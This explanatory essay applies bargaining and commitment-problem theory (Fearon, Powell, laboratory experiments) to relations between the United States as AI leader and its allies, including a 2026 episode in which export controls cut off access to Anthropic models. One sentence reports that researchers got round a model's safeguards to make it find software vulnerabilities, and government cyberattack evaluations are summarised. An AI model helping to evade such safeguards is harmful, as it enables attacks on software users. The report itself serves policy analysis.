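# Commitment problems and early bargaining between allies and a rising AI leader

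## What do a rising AI leader and its allies bargain over?

A commitment problem arises when two states would both prefer a deal, but one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain wars between rivals, in particular wars that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, but friendly states can face the same problem. The United States is pulling ahead in artificial intelligence (AI). Partners such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the Netherlands depend on it for the strongest AI systems, while American firms depend on US allies for much of the equipment those systems require. The partners have to decide what to ask for while the United States still needs them, and how far they can rely on its promises about later years.

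An AI leader is a state whose firms and government control the strongest AI systems and whose lead others expect to grow. Today that usually means the United States. A middle power is a rich or capable state that supplies things the leader needs but builds no leading AI system. It may still build weaker ones. South Korea, for example, produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to Korean government figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). None of the Korean models matches the best.

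### The access cut-off of June 2026

Until the spring of 2026, foreign customers could buy the best American AI models on much the same terms as domestic customers. That changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic said it would not release the model generally. It instead gave access to eleven named partners, most of them large American technology firms, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. According to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the first list included no firm or government from outside the United States (the essay calls the model Mythos 5, which is its successor's name). Britain was at least a partial exception. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced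 models, got access and published an evaluation in April, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026).

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in "more than 15 countries" to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new organisations included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. The countries included Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

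A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Both models were unavailable within days. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued Anthropic an export-control directive requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

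The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and the order a misunderstanding. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says the company had failed to take the warning seriously.

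Allied governments reacted at once. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that the episode showed the danger of relying on a few American providers, as Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reported. At the G7 summit in Evian, leaders and their delegations discussed the matter with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. They considered restoring access for selected "trusted partners", according to diplomats cited in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Nobody had settled whether these partners would be countries or companies.

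Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence rule for Mythos 5, and those that Anthropic then reconnected were American. The US government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. The day before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's international partners as still subject to talks with the government.

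*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that access to the best models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, regardless of alliances. The nineteen-day episode supports this conclusion because the order required the exclusion of allied users, while American customers lost the models only as a side effect. Still, the order was not aimed at allies, and a weaker substitute was immediately available. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, finds no precedent for a licence rule that covers every foreign person regardless of country. The department had also long held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada has sued on the ground that the order exceeded the government's powers, so the legal basis may not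 survive, though an ally would be unwise to count on that.

The episode also helps to clarify what allies are asking for. Frontier access is the right and practical ability to use the most capable AI models, on stated terms. In June foreign users lost the right, while American users kept it but lost the practical ability. The organisations that Lutnick readmitted on 26 June had both, but the terms let the Secretary change the list "at any time".

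### What each side has to offer

At Evian, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, based the allies' case on "complementary strengths", with the US offering its models and Europe a leading market for industrial AI, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The two sides have more than this to bargain over, and Brookings, Leicht and Chatham House between them mention most of what follows.

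| What allies supply | Where it mainly comes from | What the leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, optics, measuring tools, wafers | The Netherlands (the firm ASML), other European states, Japan | The means to print advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Memory fast enough to keep AI processors busy |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | Finished processors |
| Sites, electricity and local consent for data centres | Any state with land and power to spare | Room to build when American sites, turbines and political patience run short |
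| Capital and customers | Europe, Japan, South Korea | Money for construction and revenue afterwards |
| Industrial data | Japan and other manufacturing economies | Records from factory floors for training robots and industrial AI |
| Military bases and diplomatic backing | Treaty allies | Reach abroad and support for American technology policy |

In return, the leader offers frontier access, the processors and cloud services on which allied economies run their AI, and protection, including the old military guarantee and newer help against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The two sides don't bargain over these goods separately. Brookings expects that if middle powers built their own joint AI capacity, Washington might use its security relationships to discourage them.

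Washington evidently values diplomatic backing, though it may look like the least concrete item in the table. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August and Brookings discusses, would tell partners that signing is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft never names China, and its literal wording could cover a purely European and Asian project.

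Private firms own the models and most of what is in the table, so governments bargain mainly through what they can license, forbid, subsidise or tax. Frontier access is hard for allies to secure because either the developer or the leader's government can refuse it. On 2 June, Anthropic offered its restricted model to institutions in more than 15 countries, and ten days later the government barred foreigners from its next model.

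Analysts disagree somewhat about whether allies should treat their supplies as bargaining chips. Leicht wants states that host bases or sell key exports to use them to compel a stable deal now. Brookings warns that using chip equipment to apply pressure would invite the confrontation middle powers need to avoid, and prefers to present mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. These positions are closer than they sound, because mutual dependence restrains Washington only if Washington believes it would lose something if cooperation stopped.

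### The basic bargaining model

The simplest model reduces all this to three numbers. The first is the value the two sides create by working together, usually called the pie. The other two are the sides' outside options, meaning the best each side can do if it walks away from the bargain.

Suppose cooperation is worth 100 a year. If talks fail, the leader makes 50, with more expensive chips and fewer data centres, and the ally makes 20, with freely available models and whatever it can build at home. The bargaining surplus is the value of cooperation minus what the parties could secure alone, which here is 100 minus 70, or 30. The ally will refuse anything below 20, and the leader will refuse anything below 50, which leaves at most 50 for the ally. Both are therefore better off with any deal that gives the ally between 20 and 50 than with no deal.

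Let V be the total value to be divided, a the ally's outside option, and l the leader's. The surplus is V − a − l, and both sides gain from any deal in which the ally's share x satisfies a < x < V − l.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for picking one deal from a range like this: choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If the parties can divide the pie freely, this means splitting the surplus equally, so the ally gets 20 + 15 = 35 and the leader gets 50 + 15 = 65. In practice, a side that loses little by waiting, or that knows more about the other's alternatives, may get more than half of the surplus.

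The bottom of the range, 20, is what the ally can get without the leader, and the top, 50, is what the leader would lose without the ally. An ally can therefore improve its position by finding better substitutes for American AI or by becoming harder to replace. Suppliers vary greatly in how hard they are to replace. If the leader could credibly threaten to spoil the ally's alternatives, so that failing to reach a deal left the ally with 10, the surplus would grow from 30 to 40, but an equal split would give the ally only 30 instead of 35.

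By one rough measure, an ally's outside option in cybersecurity is clearly worse than the leading American models but still worth something. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined one such substitute, Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free to download. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten tries, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The comparison probably overstates what an ordinary customer would be missing, because the testers had switched off the American models' usual safeguards.

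An ally that builds its own AI systems has only a partial alternative to a deal with the leader if those systems need the leader's chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and industry with money from 44 companies and organisations, plans to run on about 27,500 processors from the American firm Nvidia.

The model also assumes that both sides will keep any deal they make, which is a lot to assume of a state that expects to be much stronger in a few years.

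### Why many expect the balance to move

Much of the expectation rests on the speed of progress. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon of the best models doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly software work.

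The horizon, meaning the length of task a model can handle, grew a little more than threefold a year at the old pace and grows tenfold at the new one, so the same delay now leaves an ally further behind. Leicht points out that in late May a handful of American firms had a head start of about two months with the most capable model. Someone two months behind the frontier would have a model that handles tasks about four-fifths as long as the best model can at the old pace, but only about two-thirds as long at the new one.

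If followers improve as fast as the leader, they stay the same number of months behind, so rapid progress alone doesn't shift the bargain. Leicht gives two arguments that the gap may widen. First, strong models help to build stronger ones, and the revenue they earn buys more computing power, so a lead may increase over time. Second, in some fields, such as cyberattack and defence or financial trading, no fixed level of capability may be enough, because how good an AI needs to be depends on what the opponent's AI can do.

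Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Brookings reports that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. By comparison, the European Union's tender for AI "gigafactories" offers up to €10 billion of public money.

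Bargaining power seems likely to shift towards the United States, but it is unclear how far. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, and Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks is narrowing. Faster growth in AI also means more orders for lithography machines and memory, which might strengthen some allies for years. Still, the expectation of a shift is enough to affect bargaining today, since both sides have to decide whether to deal now or later.

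In the example, suppose the pie stays at 100 but the leader learns to do without much of what the ally sells, and its outside option rises from 50 to 70. The surplus falls to 10, and an equal split gives the ally 25 instead of 35. A growing pie can make the same process harder to see. Suppose cooperation comes to be worth 200, and the leader could make 150 alone while the ally could still make only 20. The ally still gets 35, but its share of the total drops from 35% to 17.5%.

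The extreme case is decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. A two-month head start in finding software flaws doesn't qualify, nor does a monopoly in one industry or a lead that rivals could close before the leader had made lasting use of it. Decisive advantage is also a stronger idea than the "decisive lead" that Anthropic, in its April announcement, wants the United States and its allies to keep, which is a lead that allies share. Whether any state could gain decisive advantage through AI is in dispute. If one did, its outside option would be close to the entire pie, and its ally would get whatever the leader chose to leave it.

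## Why can a rising state not promise future restraint?

It is not obvious why two sides would ever fail to reach a deal that leaves both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) raised this question about war, where failure does the most harm. The winner may gain more from a war than it loses, but both sides would do better still if they agreed beforehand to the settlement the war would produce and skipped the fighting.

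Suppose two states have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War, their outside option, is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any division that gives each side more than $30 and less than $70. More generally, let p be the probability that state A wins, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and its opponent B, as shares of the prize. Both sides then prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is a + b, so the range exists whenever war costs either side anything.

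Even a state that is certain to lose has some bargaining power. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) points out that it can still inflict losses on its opponent, which may concede a little to avoid them.

The argument assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that maintaining peace costs nothing. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisible prizes don't really change the puzzle. Two states that cannot split a holy site could draw lots for it, with each state's odds matching its chance of winning a war, and both would avoid the losses of war. The difficulty is that the loser of the draw might fight anyway. The assumption about the cost of peace matters more, since a state that must pay for a large army forever to deter an attack may prefer one war that removes the threat.

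Fearon concludes that rational states can fail to reach a good deal for essentially two reasons. They may misjudge each other, because each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each gains by bluffing. Or they may see a deal that both want but not trust each other to keep it. Powell doubts that bluffing explains long conflicts, because after a few years of civil war each side knows fairly well what the other can do. He also doesn't think that uncertainty about Hitler's aims led Britain to war in 1939, since Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about them.

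### Fear of the later peace

Fearon finds a common explanation of preventive war incomplete. In that explanation, a declining state expects an attack later and prefers to fight while it is still strong. But a rising state doesn't want a war while it is weak, so it has a strong incentive to offer the declining state concessions, now and in later years. The explanation also leaves unclear why the declining state should expect an attack at all, if a later war would be just as wasteful as a present one.

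Fearon argues that the rising state would have to keep paying the declining state after the power shift, when it has a better alternative and nobody can make it pay. The declining state may fight even if it expects no attack, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. In the Gulf War of 1991, for example, nobody thought that Iraq would go on from Kuwait to invade the United States. On Fearon's reading, the war was meant to stop one state from gaining enough control over oil to have great leverage over the countries that needed it.

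A rising state can be unable to promise restraint even if it is neither aggressive nor deceitful. In the model, both governments know each other's aims and want to avoid war. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans that would endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have been glad to promise restraint if that had removed the danger of an early attack. But once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to accept a bolder policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one whatever its leaders had originally intended. Fearon doesn't think that this alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down in July 1914, and fear of decline mainly made them more willing to risk war.

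The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, the rising state could not exploit its new strength, and nobody would need to fight now. But both sides know that when the time comes, the declining state will do better by giving in.

### The most a rising state can credibly offer

Powell turned this reasoning into a general condition. Two sides divide a pie of size 1 in every period. They can agree on how to divide today's pie, but they can't bind themselves to any later division. A pie that arrives next period is worth only δ of a pie today, where δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the sides care about the future. All the pies from today onwards are together worth

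B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Each side can also act without agreement, using force or some other kind of power to secure a share of everything from now on, but this wastes part of the total. A side's lock-in payoff is what it can secure this way. Let D be the declining side's lock-in payoff today, R the rising side's today, and R′ the rising side's in the next period. R′ is larger than R because power is shifting toward the rising side.

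To persuade the declining side not to act now, the rising side can hand over all of today's pie, which is worth 1, and promise a share of the later pies. Next period, all the pies still to come will be worth B, and the rising side will be able to take R′ of that. Nobody would believe a promise to settle for less than R′, because the rising side could break it. The most it can credibly promise the declining side from the later pies is therefore B − R′, which is worth δ(B − R′) today.

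So the best credible offer is 1 + δ(B − R′), and bargaining fails if the declining side can lock in more than that:

D > 1 + δ(B − R′)

Today's pie plus the discounted value of all later pies is just the value of all the pies, so 1 + δB equals B. The condition then becomes

D + δR′ > B.

In other words, what the declining side can take now and what the rising side can take next period add up to more than there is, and no division can satisfy both. Subtracting R + D from each side gives the form that Powell uses:

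δR′ − R > B − (R + D)

Bargaining fails when the power shift over one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, even if both sides know everything about each other. The shift is measured by the growth in what the rising side can lock in.

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) proves the general result and shows that little of it depends on armies. The same inequality accounts for several models that other scholars had built for different purposes. In one, a rich elite stages a coup during an economic crisis because the poor majority can't promise to keep taxes low afterwards. In another, rebels fight while a government is temporarily weak because it will have no reason to honour a generous settlement once it recovers. In a third, a political party that expects to lose office may tie up its policies in rigid procedures so that its successors can't undo them, even though the procedures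 also do the party some harm.

The condition also depends on a limit to how much the rising side can pay today. If it could borrow against its future gains and hand over a large sum at once, it would have less need to make promises about the future. Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, mentions capital markets and foreign aid as possible sources of such money.

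### A worked example

Powell applies the condition to a version of Fearon's model. Two states dispute a territory that yields 1 per round, and the declining state makes an offer each round. If they fight, the winner takes the whole territory permanently, but the war destroys a fraction d of its value. The rising state would win a war with probability p in the first round and p + Δ in every later round.

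Let p be 0.3, d be 0.2 and δ be 0.9. All the rounds together are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a war would leave 8 of that. The rising state can lock in 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 today and the declining state 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The bargaining surplus is 10 − 8 = 2, which is exactly what a war would destroy. Bargaining fails if

0.9 × 8 × (0.3 + Δ) − 2.4 > 2,

which means that Δ has to be greater than about 0.31. The rising state's chance of winning would have to jump from 30% to more than 61% in a single round. For other numbers, the threshold is d/[δ(1 − d)] + p(1 − δ)/δ.

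The table compares a smaller jump with a larger one.

| | Chance of winning rises to 0.5 | Chance of winning rises to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| What the declining state can lock in now | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| What the rising state can lock in next round | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| The most the declining state can get in peace | 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4 | 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 |
| Power shift | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Bargaining surplus | 2 | 2 |
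| Result | Peace | War |

With the smaller jump, the declining state takes the whole pie in the first round and 60% of it afterwards. It still does better than it would by fighting.

With the larger jump, some deals would still leave both states better off than war. If the declining state got 65% of every pie and the rising state 35%, they would have 6.5 and 3.5, compared with 5.6 and 2.4 from fighting. But from the second round onwards, the rising state could get 5.6 by going to war and only 3.5 by keeping to the deal. The threat of war would be enough to raise its share from 35% to 56%. The declining state expects this, so it attacks in the first round, and the war destroys a fifth of the total value. If the rising state could hand over another 0.64 in the first round, about two-thirds of one round's pie, the declining state would have nothing to gain from war.

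The problem gets worse as states become more patient. The threshold for war falls to about 0.26 at a discount factor of 0.99, and it approaches 0.25 as the states come to value the future almost as much as the present. Below a discount factor of 0.55, no shift is large enough to cause a war, even one that makes the rising state certain to win. This is because a government that cares only about the next year or two has little reason to fight over what comes later.

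The share of value that conflict destroys matters more. If a war destroyed half of the value instead of a fifth, no power shift could make it worthwhile, however patient the states were. If it destroyed only 5%, a power shift of about 0.09 would be enough at the original discount factor. Few governments would wreck an alliance over a modest shift in power. For allies, the ways of acting alone that destroy little value are the ones to watch, because they may be rational in response to quite a small shift.

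### Who sets the terms afterwards

The threshold of 0.31 assumes that the declining state still makes the offers after the shift, which favours peace. The declining state therefore keeps the whole surplus, and the rising state gets only what it could have taken by force. In Fearon's model, the rising state instead makes a demand in every round, and after the shift it leaves its opponent barely enough to prevent a war. Powell's handbook chapter has a similar version, in which the side gaining power can credibly promise only today's pie plus what the other side could get by fighting in the next period.

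This greatly affects the result. The table uses the same numbers as before and adds a middle case in which the states split the surplus equally after the shift.

| Who gets the surplus after the shift | Rise in the chance of winning that leads to war (δ = 0.9) | Threshold for very patient states |
|---|---|---|
| The declining state | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Both equally | 0.19 | 0.125 |
| The rising state | 0.06 | Close to 0 |

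The jump from 0.3 to 0.5, which did not lead to war under the earlier assumptions, now does in two of the three cases. When Powell's inequality holds, bargaining fails no matter who makes the offers, but bargaining can still fail when it doesn't hold if the declining side expects the other to dictate terms later. How worried an ally should be therefore depends on how much bargaining power it will have left after the shift, as well as on the size of the shift.

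### Fast and slow shifts

The condition compares the surplus with the shift in one period, so a gradual rise looks safer than a sudden one. In the worked example, where the declining state makes the offers, a total rise of 0.4 leads to war if it comes all at once but not if it comes in three equal steps. This is because the declining state can take the whole pie in each round while the shift is under way, and a slower shift gives it more of those rounds. In present value, it gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 over the three rounds and another 3.21 from everything after that. The total, 5.92, exceeds the 5.6 it could get by fighting.

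A power shift can stay below the one-round threshold in every period and still be large enough in total to cause a war. If power shifts in two steps of 0.2, each step is well below that threshold, but the declining state can get at most 1 + 0.9 + 3.56 = 5.46 in peace, so it fights in the first round.

Krainin (2015) derives a condition for such longer shifts, which implies that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, and that a shift that causes war may do so only after some delay. For example, if the jump of 0.4 is certain to come but is ten rounds away, the declining state has no reason to fight today, because it can enjoy several more rounds of peace and attack just before the jump. A long period of good relations is therefore weak evidence that the two sides have solved their commitment problem.

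The more patient the declining side is, the more slowly power must shift for peace to last. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rise of 0.4 rules out lasting peace even if it takes 23 rounds. Peace depends on how far the balance will move within the time that the declining side cares about. If a round is a year, a government that plans for decades has to take a gradual shift almost as seriously as an abrupt one.

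Powell himself suspected that differences in economic growth change the military balance too slowly to cause wars in the way his theory describes, although he admitted that realistic numbers for such simple models are very hard to choose. In the handbook chapter he again called the required shift very large and left open how much the mechanism matters in practice. Krainin's result weakens the objection about speed, since small shifts can add up. It doesn't show that real shifts have been large enough, which would take historical and statistical evidence.

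### Why decline alone is not enough

As the worked example shows, a declining state can lose a good deal of power and still do better in peace, because the rising state would rather make concessions than fight. Fearon explicitly rejects the common reading of the theory, that any declining state has a reason to fight. That reading is nearly right only when both sides are very patient and the rising state will later keep the entire surplus.

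Neither a large imbalance of power nor the lack of anyone to enforce agreements is enough to create a commitment problem. If power is lopsided but stable, R′ equals R, and the left side of Powell's inequality is negative. The surplus is never negative, so the inequality can't hold. A small country next to a large one gets a small share every year, but it has no reason to act today rather than tomorrow.

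The declining side must also stand to lose something it could still secure now. In the earlier example, the ally's share fell from 35 to 25 a year as the leader learned to do without it. But the ally can get 20 a year by walking away, whether it leaves today or in five years. Any deal it would accept in the meantime gives it more than 20, so it gains nothing by leaving early.

The calculation changes if the ally's own option is about to lose most of its value. Suppose the ally could secure 40 a year by acting now, perhaps by using a supply that the leader can't yet replace, but only 10 a year if it waits. If the leader can then secure 80 a year alone, the most it can credibly leave the ally is 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, even if the ally gets all 100 in the first year, the offer is worth 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280, which is less than the 400 it would get by acting now.

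## Do people and states behave as the theory predicts?

The models predict a sharp switch from peace to war once a power shift passes a certain size. An experimenter can set the size of the shift in a laboratory and count the rejected offers, but researchers studying real governments have to work out, often decades later, what leaders expected to happen.

### Refusing deals in the laboratory

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested the claim that patience makes the problem worse. In each round, one student in a pair proposed how to divide a pie, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. After a rejection, both lost a fifth of a pie, and a lottery gave one of them that round's pie and all later ones. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% in every later round, the same jump that led to war in the earlier worked example. After each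 round, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue, with a 70% chance of another round for 36 of the students and a 30% chance for the other 36.

According to the model, responders should reject any first offer in the long game, which has the longer expected future, and accept about 73% of the pie in the short game. In the second half of each session, they rejected 63% of first offers in the long game and 51% in the short one. This result is fairly weak (p = 0.08), partly because proposers in the short game offered too little, at 63% of the pie on average. When the offer was at least 70% of the pie, the difference was much clearer, with responders rejecting 61% in the long game and 35% in the short one. Overall rejection rates were almost identical in the first half of the sessions, so the students seem to have needed practice to anticipate later rounds.

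Both of Tingley's groups faced some risk of later exploitation, whereas Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, compared bargaining with and without a commitment problem. Seventy Harvard students bargained in pairs over 10 points, in two stages. A fight in the first stage left each player with 3 points. By the second stage one player had become stronger, and a fight left that player with 5 points and the other with 1. The rising player's first demand was binding for both stages in half of the rounds, but in the other half that player could raise it in the second stage.

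In Quek's experiment, 20% of pairings ended in war when demands were binding, compared with 59% when they were not. When Quek swapped the rules halfway through, war rose from 22% to 67% of pairings among students who lost the binding rule and fell from 63% to 25% among those who gained it. Rising players who were free to break their word did so 93% of the time. Declining players evidently expected this, since 89% of the wars without binding demands began in the first stage.

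Still, 71 of the 174 pairings without binding demands ended peacefully, usually with the declining player getting less than the rising player had first proposed. When the reduced offer was still worth more than fighting, the declining player accepted it 88% of the time. Declining states in Fearon's model give in later for the same reason.

Quek also tested Fearon's other explanation of war, private information. Half of the students didn't know what a fight would cost their opponent, but their pairings ended in war about as often as the rest (39% against 40%). However, the possible costs were all modest, and everybody knew exactly how power would shift.

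*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports the widest set of tests, run with 470 students in Nanjing. In each of two stages, the rising player offered the declining player a share of 10 tokens. The declining player could fight in either stage for all 20 tokens, at a cost of 5 to each side, with an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and 30% in the second. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. Peace was worth at most 10, because the rising player could hand over all of the first 10 tokens but had no reason to share the second 10.

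| Version of the game | Predicted outcome | Declining players who fought at once |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (70% chance of winning at first) | Peace | 41.0% |
| Second-stage offer is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players exchange messages beforehand | War | 28.9% |
| Same pair plays all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| A fight costs each side 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| A fight costs each side 1 token | War | 71.8% |

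The smaller shift, the binding offer and the changes in cost all moved behaviour in the predicted direction, but rates stayed far from the predicted 100% or 0%. With the smaller shift, a quarter of declining players turned down an immediate offer of all 10 tokens, even though a fight was worth only 9. Judging by the first two rows, the commitment problem explains about 16 percentage points of the 57% war rate. Much of the rest seems to come from stingy offers and people's dislike of them. The comparison is demanding, though, because the value of fighting differed by only two tokens.

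Binding promises helped much less in Nanjing than at Harvard, probably because rising players promised too little. They had to offer 11 of the 20 tokens to match the value of a fight, and in 42% of cases they offered less. Declining players fought in 60% of those cases, compared with 32% when the promise was large enough. Rising players earned an average of 3.6 tokens a round with binding promises and 3.7 without, while declining players' earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. Non-binding plans announced by rising players had no detectable effect on the decision to fight.

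All these models assume that people reason backwards from a later, worse bargain. Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017), in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, tested this by measuring subjects' skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. Subjects did reject offers when they expected the opponent's power to grow. But arousal interfered with their ability to think ahead and seems to have made them less prone to commitment problems. A second experiment imitated institutions meant to solve such problems, and these worked on individuals.

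### Estimating what leaders expected

The theory is hard to test outside the laboratory because it depends on how much power rivals expect a state to gain. Standard data sets record how much power the state had each year, but nobody recorded what its rivals expected.

One solution is to use what happened later. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, checks, for every pair of states in every year, whether later changes in their balance of power go together with more militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force. This method is simple, but it assumes that leaders foresaw the future correctly. Also, when a preventive war succeeds in stopping a rival's rise, the later data show no rise, so the wars that best fit the theory seem to have no cause.

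*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) instead uses a statistical model to forecast power, and from that estimates each state's chance of winning a future war against each other state. When a state's chance went up, the other state became more likely to start a war against it, as the theory predicts. Such a forecast is closer to what a leader might have believed at the time, although a frightened cabinet might have judged the odds differently from a well-informed statistician. War between any two states in any one year is so rare that even doubling the risk would leave nearly all power shifts peaceful.

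Earlier statistical work was less encouraging. Tingley, citing a 2003 study by Douglas Lemke, notes that researchers dispute how much the preventive motive explains and that it is difficult to measure. The theory's other quantities are no easier to measure. To estimate how much governments care about the future, Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009) used economic growth, the time until the next election and shared membership of international organisations. Tingley doubts, with some reason, that these measure only patience.

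Archives can sometimes show what leaders expected. Quek studied Japan's policy deliberations before and after the United States cut off Japan's oil supply in 1941. Japan depended on imported oil, so the embargo meant that its relative power would soon fall sharply. Its leaders quickly came to actively support war. Because the shock was sudden and the records cover the periods before and after it, this is better evidence than a story of decline followed by war. But it is only one case, and the shock was unusually clear.

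### Why most power shifts pass peacefully

Relative power changes all the time, and most of these changes don't end in fighting. Abbink and colleagues report that Graham Allison counted war in 12 of 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. This popular figure is not the rate at which power shifts lead to war, because Allison selected cases in which there was already a challenge.

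Most shifts are probably too small or too slow to meet the theory's conditions. This reply is too convenient on its own, though, because one can call any shift too small once it has passed peacefully. Two other replies give independent reasons.

First, states can bargain over power itself. Chadefaux (2011) points out that states create demilitarised zones and abandon arms programmes to reassure others. In Chadefaux's model, a power shift leads to war only if something, such as domestic politics or third parties, prevents the two sides from negotiating over what makes them powerful.

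Second, other states may deter the dangerous shifts before they begin. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Kocher, 2013) describes Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that large, fast shifts almost always come from a decision to build new military capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, and not from differences in economic growth. Such programmes take years to complete. A stronger state that can see one under way can threaten to strike before the weapons are ready, which deters the weaker state from starting. On this account, preventive war happens only when other states are unsure what is being built. Kocher's example of a harmless shift is the rapid growth of Japan and West Germany relative to the United States in the 1980s, which the United States never treated as a security threat. Kocher attributes this to gradual growth and to both countries' decision not to build powerful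 militaries. Both were also American allies, so we can't use this example to separate the effect of a slow shift from that of friendly relations.

Uncertainty also matters because leaders misjudge trends. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to stop a nuclear programme that didn't exist. The theory is about what leaders expect, so such mistakes don't contradict it, but they make it much harder to use for prediction, because an analyst would have to forecast both the shift and the leaders' mistakes about it. The laboratory results are little help here, because Tingley, Quek, and Abbink and colleagues all told their players exactly how large the shift would be and when it would come, and nobody can give an ally of the United States that information about AI.

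### Fitting the theory to events afterwards

A more damaging objection is that the theory can explain any war once it has happened, because no state can fully bind itself and in almost any conflict some state was gaining on another. For the First World War, Abbink and colleagues mention one account in which Germany was rising and Britain declining, and another in which Germany feared the rise of Russia. In Fearon's version, Austria-Hungary was declining relative to Russia. These accounts can all be true, since power was shifting between several pairs of states at once, but a historian who chooses the pair after the war will always find one that fits the theory.

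Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, makes a related criticism of the explanation based on uncertainty. If states don't know whether a crisis will end in war, then the same uncertainty must be present in crises that end peacefully, so it can't explain why some crises lead to war and others don't. The argument applies less directly to commitment problems, which don't depend on uncertainty, but it still raises a fair question about them, because states are equally unable to bind themselves in the years when they don't fight.

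This objection mostly does not apply to the experiments, because the experimenters fixed the payoffs and derived the predictions before anyone played, and some predictions failed. Proposers in Tingley's short game offered less than the model predicted, and war rates in the Nanjing experiment were far from the predicted all or nothing. Bell and Johnson's approach also helps, because it applies one forecasting rule to every pair of states, which leaves less room to pick convenient cases.

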